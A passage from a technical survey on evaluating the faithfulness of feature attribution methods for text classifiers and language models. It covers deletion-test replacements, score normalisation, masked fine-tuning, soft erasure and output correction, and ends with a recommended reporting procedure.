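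Some differences between models remained. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model trained on IMDB and 0.44 for the corresponding RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa may fit the methods' assumptions, such as features acting independently, less well. The mask token could also matter, because the limits come from the same altered texts as the score. If those texts are unfamiliar to the model, the best ordering may be the one that best exploits that unfamiliarity. Normalised AOPC measures how close a ranking comes to the best one under a particular replacement, and a different replacement would have different limits.

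The computation is manageable for small models. With B = 5, BERT took about a minute on one A100 GPU for a text with 100 features, and about ten minutes for a text with 512 tokens. AG News needed B = 1,000, possibly because several words had to be removed before the prediction changed. At that setting, its median text of 37 words requires about 1.4 million model runs.

### Comparing models with the unknown token

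Crothers and colleagues had already warned against comparing models by scores of this kind. Their measure, fidelity, depends on how many tokens the tester must replace before the predicted class changes:

```
fidelity = 1 − average share of tokens replaced when the prediction changes
```

A text whose prediction never changes counts as fully replaced and adds nothing to the score. The tests covered a BERT and a RoBERTa classifier on each of four datasets, using 1,600 texts in total. Integrated gradients ranked the words, and the unknown token replaced them. Each cell gives BERT before the slash and RoBERTa after it. Macro F1 measures classification quality with equal weight for every class.

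| Dataset | Macro F1 | Fidelity | Texts whose prediction never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.0 / 92.0 | 49.1 / 45.5 | 35.0% / 35.5% |
| Wikipedia toxic comments | 90.3 / 90.7 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 9.0% / 86.0% |
| Civil Comments, also on toxicity | 83.6 / 83.0 | 10.3 / 5.0 | 88.0% / 94.0% |
| Tweets on climate change | 65.0 / 74.6 | 67.8 / 72.2 | 5.5% / 14.0% |

On the Wikipedia comments, the two models classify equally well, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. About 91% of the comments in the validation set are non-toxic, and deleting words from a non-toxic comment is unlikely to make it toxic. RoBERTa's unchanged answers are therefore arguably better, although they lower its score. BERT changed its answer on 91% of the texts, after an average of about two-thirds of the tokens had been deleted. Most of those changes must have been from non-toxic to toxic, so the gap in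 fidelity probably reflects how each model classifies a text made up mostly of unknown tokens.

Crothers and colleagues also averaged the vectors in each model's second-to-last layer and found that replacing more tokens moved these averages away from those of ordinary texts. This confirms that the altered texts are unusual inputs for the models, but it doesn't prove that this caused the gaps in fidelity. The researchers accept fidelity scores for comparing explanations of the same model, but not for judging one model more interpretable than another, as an earlier study had done when it suggested that RoBERTa was less interpretable than BERT.

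If no ordering can change the prediction for a text, the best and worst rankings have the same score. The normalised score would then be zero divided by zero, so knowing the limits would not make fidelity usable for that text.

### Searching for the best ranking

If a search can find the ranking with the highest score, a tester could use that ranking as the explanation. Zhou and Shah (2022) propose this in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, and Edin and colleagues adapted their beam search. Zhou and Shah search for a single ranking that maximises comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, which equals the area between the two deletion curves. They tested the search on a RoBERTa classifier for film reviews, removing words from sentences that averaged 19 words.

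| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, B = 100 | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradients | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

The search took 4.37 seconds per explanation, compared with 4.75 for LIME. With a beam size of 1, it took 0.38 seconds and still beat LIME, with a difference of 0.697.

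If AOPC were normalised with 0.02 and 0.74 from these averages as rough limits, LIME's comprehensiveness would be 0.92 and random order's would be just over 0.25. In a model that only adds up weights, random order's normalised score averages exactly 0.5. A normalised score of 0.3 can therefore be close to or below that of random order, so testers still need a random baseline.

Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who accepts comprehensiveness and sufficiency as measures of quality would use LIME instead of the search. One answer is that a ranking built to maximise a score may exploit quirks of that score, which they tested in several ways. The search changed the prediction by removing the fewest words, 25.2% compared with 28.1% for LIME. Adding random noise to the rankings lowered the search's comprehensiveness slightly faster than that of other methods, but the search still scored higher even when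 the noise had swapped many words.

The search's clear lead in comprehensiveness did not carry over consistently to tests in which Zhou and Shah knew which words the model had to use. They gave reviews random labels and planted words that revealed the label, so that a newly trained model could succeed only by relying on them. They measured what share of the top-ranked words were planted ones. The search, LIME and leave-one-out all found every planted single word. When sentences were planted in reviews of both classes, the search scored 0.67 and LIME 0.72, but when they were planted in only one class, the search scored 0.92 and LIME 0.84. When the clues were punctuation and small words such as "a" or "the", SHAP did best in both versions of the test.

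All the deletion tests in these experiments removed words, so they don't show whether the search would also win with a different replacement. There is good reason to doubt that it would. In the example "a complete waste of time", the best ranking under removal loses under infill, and Basu and Chakraborty found that win rates for Llama 3.1 dropped to 35.1% in Hindi and 37.3% in Chinese with infill. The search can optimise for any replacement, but the tester has to choose the replacement by some other means.

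Zhou and Shah conclude more broadly that any score can be turned into an attribution method by maximising it, and any attribution method into a score by measuring closeness to its output. They therefore want researchers to test whether explanations help people with practical tasks, such as finding a model's errors. Such tests avoid the circularity, but they measure usefulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish from faithfulness.

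### Rescaling by a reference input

A cheaper approach is to compare each fall with the fall for an input that contains no evidence. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, use an empty text as this reference and call the total fall the null difference:

```
null difference              = max(0, f(x) − f(reference))
normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference
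normalised sufficiency       = 1 − sufficiency / null difference
```

They count any rise in output as a fall of zero and limit both normalised scores to between 0 and 1, where higher is better. This needs only one extra run of the model per text.

Carton and colleagues used these scores to test passages that human annotators had marked as evidence. One dataset contained Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks. Annotators marked nothing in the harmless comments, and the model predicted "no attack" for an empty text, so an empty explanation looked almost perfectly sufficient. Normalising the scores corrected this. It also evened out comprehensiveness between the two classes of a fact-checking dataset, but not between positive and negative film reviews.

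The score's weakness is that its denominator, the null difference, can be very small or zero. For one harmless comment, "makes sense . have a good one .", the null difference was 0.029. Deleting words that lowered the probability by 0.015 would score about 0.5, and any fall of 0.029 or more would score 1. If the model is more confident about the empty text than about the comment, the null difference is zero and the score is undefined. Basu and Chakraborty's retention score, which also uses an empty text, has a similar problem.

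The choice of reference can matter as much as the choice of replacement. Suppose the model's output for a text is 0.90, and deleting the top tokens lowers it by 0.10. If the reference output is 0.40, normalised comprehensiveness is 0.20. If the reference output is 0.85, the ratio is 2, which is capped at 1.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, used a sequence of zeros as the reference instead. They found that normalised scores often rose when a classifier was tested on texts from a different source than its training data. For a classifier trained on Yelp, the sufficiency of attention weights scaled by their gradients rose from 0.32 on Yelp to 0.45 on SST. But the score for a random order rose too, from 0.23 to 0.41, so the gap between the two narrowed. They therefore recommend judging explanations by their distance from a random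 baseline.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, rescale the whole curve for models that take both images and text. The original input scores 1, and the fully altered input, with padding tokens in place of words and a blurred copy in place of the image, scores 0. They also stop the deletion curve from rising after a fall, which would hide the recovery in the "beautiful images" example. If the curve ended with only "words" left, the unknown-token curve would run from 99.1 to 94.8, a range of 4.3 points. Replacing "beautiful" would lower the rescaled curve from 1 to 0.65, although the probability fell by only 1.5 points. From the third replacement onwards, the curve would stay at 0, as if no evidence were left.

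Normalised AOPC works better for texts whose deletion curve ends close to where it began, because the best and worst orderings can still give very different scores. Its denominator, the gap between those two scores, is small only when the order of deletion hardly matters, and is always zero for a text with one token. For either kind of normalisation, testers can reduce the influence of texts with tiny denominators by averaging the numerators and denominators separately over the test set before dividing. This gives a single score for the whole test set, with more weight on texts where the model's output changes more.

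## Ways to make the result depend less on the replacement

Normalising a score makes texts and models easier to compare, but the model still runs on the same unfamiliar inputs. Researchers have tried to address this by training models on texts with missing tokens, by erasing tokens only partly, and by correcting the model's outputs afterwards. The most direct way to test a remedy would be to rank attribution methods under several replacements, with and without the remedy, and check whether the remedy makes the rankings agree more. None of the main experiments did this, so the evidence for each remedy is indirect.

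### Training on altered inputs

Hase and colleagues add an altered copy of every example to each training batch. They keep a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the copy's tokens, replace the rest, and leave the label unchanged.

Hase and colleagues argue that an altered copy can keep its original label even when that label looks wrong, because a well-trained model learns to predict from whatever evidence is left. For example, a negative review that says "not good" may lose the word "not", leaving a copy that says "good" but is labelled negative. If 90 of every 100 copies in which only "good" remains come from positive reviews, the best output for such a copy is a 0.90 probability of being positive. Because the training data includes these copies, the model's output on an altered text has a clear meaning.

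The extra training cost little accuracy on complete texts:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Altered texts added |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.84% | 85.08% |
| BoolQ | 74.16% | 73.76% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 89.66% | 89.72% |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 58.81% | 57.35% |
| SST-2 | 92.89% | 92.43% |
| MultiRC | 68.96% | 67.76% |

The average loss is 0.7 points. The largest, on Evidence Inference, is well within that dataset's margin of error of about 3 points.

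In return, accuracy on altered texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacements almost vanished. The largest remaining difference was 2.23 points, between attention masking and zero embeddings with 80% of the tokens replaced. However, this comparison covered only BERT on SNLI. It left out infill, which was too slow to use in training, and used a separately trained model for each replacement. BERT can evidently learn to handle any of the four replacements tested, but texts with tokens removed might still be out of distribution for a model trained with attention masking.

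Comprehensiveness scores usually fell after the extra training. On BoolQ, LIME's score dropped from 52.0 to 36.3 points. Hase and colleagues think the original scores were inflated, because when the altered texts are unfamiliar to the model, it is easier to find tokens whose removal pushes its confidence to an extreme. The training may also have lowered the scores by changing which words the model uses. A model that often has to classify reviews without their strongest word learns to use the weaker ones, so removing the strongest word affects it less.

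The ranking of the methods was more stable than their scores. LIME had higher comprehensiveness than Anchors and integrated gradients on all five datasets that tested all three, with either kind of training. Anchors and integrated gradients swapped places only on FEVER, where the gaps were within the margins of error. The ranking by sufficiency was less stable, as the reversal on SNLI showed.

Training and testing also differ in that training deletes tokens at random, while a deletion test removes the most important ones first. Training on texts altered according to real attributions would match the test better, but could require up to 1,000 times as many model runs. The attributions would also change as the model learned. Hase and colleagues tried a version that needed less computation in the last round of training. The resulting scores were sometimes close to those of ordinary models, which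 suggests that this version had not made the models as robust.

### Making the mask token familiar

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) fine-tune the model on both intact and masked text. They leave half of each batch intact. For each text in the other half, they pick a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random. The model therefore trains on the full range of masking that a deletion curve covers.

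They tested this on two sizes of RoBERTa and 16 datasets, with five training runs for each combination. Performance on complete texts did not fall. Training took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and the larger model sometimes failed to learn two synthetic question-answering tasks.

Fine-tuning with masking seems to have made masked texts familiar to the models. When every token is masked, the input shows only the text's length, so a model should do at least as well as always choosing the most common class. Ordinary fine-tuned models did worse than this baseline, while models fine-tuned with masking did at least as well.

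The second check is a statistical test on values inside the model. It records the distributions of these values on randomly masked validation texts, then estimates how unlikely the values for a test text would be under them. Madsen and colleagues masked the test texts in the order given by each attribution method, which addresses the mismatch between random masking in training and ordered deletion. Only the models fine-tuned with masking passed consistently, apart from a few failures when every token was masked. Passing means that the test found no difference, which doesn't prove that there is none.

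One deletion test masks the 10% of tokens with the highest attribution, recomputes the attribution on the masked text, masks the next 10%, and so on. Task performance is plotted as tokens are masked, and the score is the area between this curve and the curve for random masking. A higher score is better, and a negative score means the attribution did worse than random masking.

| Method | SST-2 | bAbI-2 (synthetic questions) |
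|---|---|---|
| Beam search for the best masking order | 56.4 | 41.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Gradients | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient times input | −3.7 | 19.7 |

Madsen and colleagues expected leave-one-out and beam search to do well because both mask tokens and the model now handles masks properly. But the two methods could outperform the others even if masked inputs were out of distribution for the model, because the test also masks tokens. Leave-one-out has its usual advantage at the first deletion, and recomputing the scores renews much of that advantage at every step. Beam search looks for the masking order that does best on the test itself.

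Integrated gradients matches leave-one-out on bAbI-2, so the shared replacement doesn't decide every comparison. Repeating the test with tokens removed instead of replaced would help show how much the shared replacement matters. Madsen and colleagues have no results for the masking test on ordinary models, because they consider it invalid there.

Masked fine-tuning is a good way to justify one replacement, but it doesn't show that other replacements would give the same ranking. It also relies on a model pre-trained with the mask token. For decoder-only models, Madsen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, adding mask tokens during further training or telling an instruction-following model that some of the text has been redacted.

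### Whether the tested model is the deployed one

Suppose a company uses a classifier, and an auditor fine-tunes a copy of it on masked texts to test attributions. Both models give a review containing "dull and tedious" a 0.90 probability of being negative. The company's model relies almost entirely on "dull", and without that word its output falls to 0.30. The copy has learned to use "tedious" when "dull" is missing, so its output falls only to 0.80. An attribution that gives nearly all the credit to "dull" is accurate for the company's model but would score badly when tested on the copy.

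Hase and colleagues raise this objection to EVAL-X, which trains a separate model just to evaluate explanations. The objection also applies to F-Fidelity, a 2024 method that fine-tunes a copy of the deployed model on randomly masked inputs for the evaluation. The copy should stay closer to the original than a model trained from scratch would. But as the example shows, two models can make the same predictions on complete texts while using different words. Hooker and colleagues' retraining test has the same problem, and it requires training new models for every attribution method and every stage of deletion.

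The objection fails if the company deploys the altered model. There is then only one model, and any change in the words it relies on is part of what the attribution should explain. Hase et al. and Madsen et al. both recommend deploying the altered model. This requires a decision before deployment and access to the training process, so it can't help a researcher studying someone else's finished model.

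Hase and colleagues also warn against choosing an ordinary model just because its explanations score higher. Unfamiliar inputs may inflate those scores without making the model easier to explain.

### Soft erasure

Deletion tests usually treat a token as either present or missing. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, proposed erasing part of each token's embedding in proportion to the token's attribution score. They wanted to avoid erasing whole tokens and to use the size of the scores as well as their order.

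The method treats each score *a*, between 0 and 1, as a probability and decides separately for every number in the embedding whether to keep it:

```
to test sufficiency:         keep each number with probability a
to test comprehensiveness:   keep each number with probability 1 − a
otherwise:                   set the number to zero
```

If "tedious" has a score of 0.7 and its embedding has 768 numbers, the sufficiency test keeps about 538 of them and the comprehensiveness test about 230. Every token in the text goes through this at once, so the tester doesn't have to choose how many tokens to delete. The resulting fall in output is then divided by the fall for an input of all zeros:

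```
soft comprehensiveness = max(0, f(x) − f(x′)) / max(0, f(x) − f(all zeros))
soft sufficiency       = 1 − the same ratio, using the sufficiency test's x′
```

Higher is better for both scores.

Zhao and Aletras checked how often each test gave a real attribution a better score than random numbers on the same text. They used five attribution methods, four datasets and classifiers from the BERT family. For comprehensiveness, the real attribution scored better 52.9% of the time with soft erasure and 39.4% with ordinary deletion. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2% and 34.9%.

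Soft erasure is clearly better by this measure, but its results are still close to chance. Ties count as losses, which may explain some of the rates below 50%. The check also assumes that a real attribution is more faithful than a random one, but in other experiments gradient scores have sometimes been no more faithful than random ones.

The methods also ranked differently under the two kinds of test. DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, beat random scores more often than any other method under soft comprehensiveness (56.1%), but came second to last under the ordinary version (37.2%).

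Partly erasing a word's embedding still replaces it with a different input. An embedding with most of its numbers set to zero corresponds to no real word, and BERT's layer normalisation rescales what is left, so the result is not simply a weaker version of the embedding for a word such as "tedious". Zhao and Aletras argue that their test is more robust to unfamiliar inputs, but they did not measure how unfamiliar the partly erased texts were to the model.

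### Controlling how much information remains

Another problem with soft erasure is that the sufficiency test keeps more of the text for methods that give higher scores on average. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) tries to fix this. With Llama 3.1-8B on IMDB reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 tokens, DeepLIFT kept 20, and Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of zeroing a token's representation, kept 8. Random scores got 0.132 on soft sufficiency, DeepLIFT got 0.087, and Value Zeroing got 0.032.

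The revised test raises every score to a power, α, chosen so that the average score equals a target, π:

```
average of (score ^ α) over all tokens = π
```

In this invented example, two methods score the same four tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Method B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
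| Method A with α = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The original test would keep more of the text for B and could rate B better for that reason alone. With a target of 0.45, A and B get identical results. The revised test repeats this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the resulting curve.

The revised test, as the paper defines it, keeps or zeroes each token's whole embedding, whereas Zhao and Aletras erase only part of it. Every altered input is then an ordinary zero-embedding deletion of randomly chosen tokens. The scores only set each token's probability of being zeroed, and the test averages over 15 draws. This controls how many tokens are missing, but it doesn't make zero embeddings any more like the inputs the model was trained on.

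The paper also introduces an attribution method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with a measure of attention. Grad-ELLM had the best average on the revised comprehensiveness test for both Llama and Mistral, but there are three reasons to treat the result with caution:

- On one model, the BoolQ scores were so large that they dominated the average. Grad-ELLM scored 2.398 there and 0.919 on average over the five datasets. Without BoolQ, it would have come fourth.
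- On the other model, it led DeepLIFT by only 0.520 to 0.517, and the paper gives no margins of error.
- The number of layers in Grad-ELLM was chosen separately for each model and dataset, using the revised test itself. Most of the other methods ran with default settings.

Random scores were also hard to beat. On one of the models, they had the best comprehensiveness of all nine methods on SST-2.

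The result also depends on how the model reacts to the zeros. In a second version of the test, the model reused the attention weights computed for the original text, so it could not redirect attention after the deletion. On one model, Grad-ELLM then fell to seventh of nine. Both versions delete tokens in the same way, so a deletion test partly measures how the model redistributes its attention.

### Curves that count changed predictions

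The same paper compares its soft tests with deletion and insertion curves based on flip probability, the share of texts for which the predicted class has changed. Each step deletes or inserts 5% of the tokens. If an attribution is good, predictions flip early during deletion, giving a large area under the curve, and return to the original class early during insertion, giving a small one.

Counting flips avoids the choice between probabilities and log-odds, because the most probable class is the same on either scale. But it discards information, because with two classes a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a flip and a much larger fall from 0.99 to 0.51 does not. The choice of replacement still affects the result, as the fidelity scores of Crothers and colleagues showed.

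These are the average areas over IMDB, SST-2 and BoolQ:

| Method | Llama, deletion (higher is better) | Llama, insertion (lower is better) | Mistral, deletion (higher is better) | Mistral, insertion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.276 | 0.152 | 0.302 | 0.143 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.286 | 0.150 | 0.283 | 0.162 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.269 | 0.175 | 0.271 | 0.174 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.266 | 0.142 | 0.261 | 0.142 |
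| Gradient times input | 0.265 | 0.144 | 0.260 | 0.143 |
| Gradients | 0.246 | 0.152 | 0.259 | 0.140 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.245 | 0.153 | 0.252 | 0.152 |
| Random order | 0.231 | 0.213 | 0.238 | 0.224 |

Grad-ELLM ranks first on soft comprehensiveness but third on deletion for both models. On insertion, it beats only random order and ReAGent, which tries replacement words suggested by RoBERTa.

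The paper's explanation is that Grad-ELLM spreads its scores over many tokens, so small errors can change their order. This worsens its results on a curve that depends only on order, whereas well-chosen score sizes can also improve results on the soft test. The explanation is plausible, but the tests differ in other ways. The soft test measures the change in the model's probabilities for every possible next token, while the flip curves record only the predicted label. The flip curves also cover only three classification datasets, while the soft averages include two text-generation datasets as well.

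### Correcting the model's output

Sridhar and colleagues leave both the model and the altered text alone and correct the scores that come out. Their method, MCal, takes the model's list of logits, *z*, and applies a linear correction:

```
corrected logits = W × z + b
```

For a question with four possible answers, W is a table of 16 numbers and b is a list of four. MCal fits these 20 numbers on pairs of original and altered inputs, so that the corrected output for each altered input gives a high probability to the answer the model chose for the original. The model's own weights stay fixed.

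Standard training methods can find the best linear correction because the fitting problem has no misleading local optima. Fitting took five seconds or less in the reported runs. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each share of missing features, such as 10% or 20%, because the bias grows as more features go missing. A single correction for all shares usually did worse than retraining the model.

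MCal needs the model's logits, which some commercial services don't provide. It can also overfit when there are many classes. With a vocabulary of 30,000 possible next tokens, the matrix W alone would have 900 million entries.

The text experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and two sets of medical questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. MCal reduced the bias in these experiments without lowering accuracy on MedQA.

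The lower bias is weak evidence that the model now handles missing words sensibly, because MCal can fit b to match the original answer frequencies regardless of what changed them.

The evidence that MCal improves attributions comes from images. On brain scans, LIME and SHAP, a related method, had better sufficiency scores with the corrected model. For text, there is only a case study with GPT-4o-mini on selected MedQA questions. For one question, the correction raised LIME's score for "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a typical sign of the drug reaction in question, and lowered the score for "suprapubic", which describes where the pain was. A doctor might find the new scores more plausible, but that doesn't show they are more faithful to the model. Sridhar and colleagues say the result needs expert review and further tests of faithfulness.

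MCal can also change a comparison of attribution methods only to a limited extent. If a two-class classifier outputs a single log-odds value, a linear correction for a given share of missing tokens multiplies this value by one constant and adds another. For example, if deleting tokens in order A lowers the probability of the predicted class to 0.40 and order B lowers it to 0.60, adding 1 to the log-odds changes these probabilities to 0.64 and 0.80, so A still causes the larger fall. As long as the multiplier is positive, the ranking of A and B at that step can't change for any single text. It can change only in averages over several steps or texts. With three or more classes, W can mix the logits of different classes, so the ranking can also change on a single text.

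Like retraining, MCal changes the model being tested, so the results apply to the corrected model. Sridhar and colleagues intend developers to deploy that model, which would answer the objection that the test evaluates a different model from the one in use.

### A reporting procedure

Every remedy still requires choosing a replacement, so testers should report their results in a way that lets readers judge how much the choice mattered. The available evidence supports the following steps.

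1. **Name the replacement exactly.** A report should give the token inserted, whether other positions can attend to it, whether later positions shift, and whether the unit is a word or a fragment. For example: "We replaced each word with one mask token per fragment, left attention on, and kept the opening and closing tokens." For infill, it should also name the source of the words and the number of samples. This is only advice, since no experiment has tested the effect of better descriptions. The reason for it is well documented, though, because papers have used "zero" for both a zero embedding and a padding token.

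2. **Use at least two replacements that differ in kind.** Removal and infill are a good pair, while zero embeddings and padding are too similar. The reversals found in experiments support this step. But nobody has shown that a method which wins under both replacements is more faithful, so agreement should raise confidence only moderately.

3. **Include a replacement that none of the tested methods uses internally.** The evidence for this step is strong for leave-one-out and thin for integrated gradients. If every practical replacement belongs to one of the methods, the tester can report the results under each and point out which method has the advantage.

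4. **Add matched random baselines.** Basu and Chakraborty's experiments on decoder-only models support this step, since many attributions with good raw scores did worse than random sets of the same size. For soft erasure, the random scores should also keep the same average amount of text, as the 2026 revision requires.

5. **Give intervals for the differences between methods.** Each method runs on the same texts, so the tester can subtract one score from the other on each text, resample the texts many times, and report the range of the average difference. Hase and colleagues resampled both the texts and ten separately trained models. That is right for a claim about a type of model, while a claim about one deployed model needs only the texts. If the replacement is random, the interval should also reflect the variation between draws. These are standard statistical methods, and their value doesn't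 depend on any particular theory of attribution.

6. **Publish the full curves.** The plots should include the random curve, the original output and the output after every token has gone. Two methods can have the same area when one causes an early fall and the other a late one, and a curve that rises near the end often reflects the model's response to the replacement itself. The arithmetic of the area scores guarantees that they hide such differences. Whether readers draw better conclusions from the curves is untested.

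7. **State which model the test describes.** If the tester retrained the model or corrected its outputs, the report should say whether the altered version is the one in use. It is also worth repeating the test with a replacement that the training did not cover, such as removal for a model trained on mask tokens. This is advice, and it would supply the evidence that the experiments on training with altered inputs lack.
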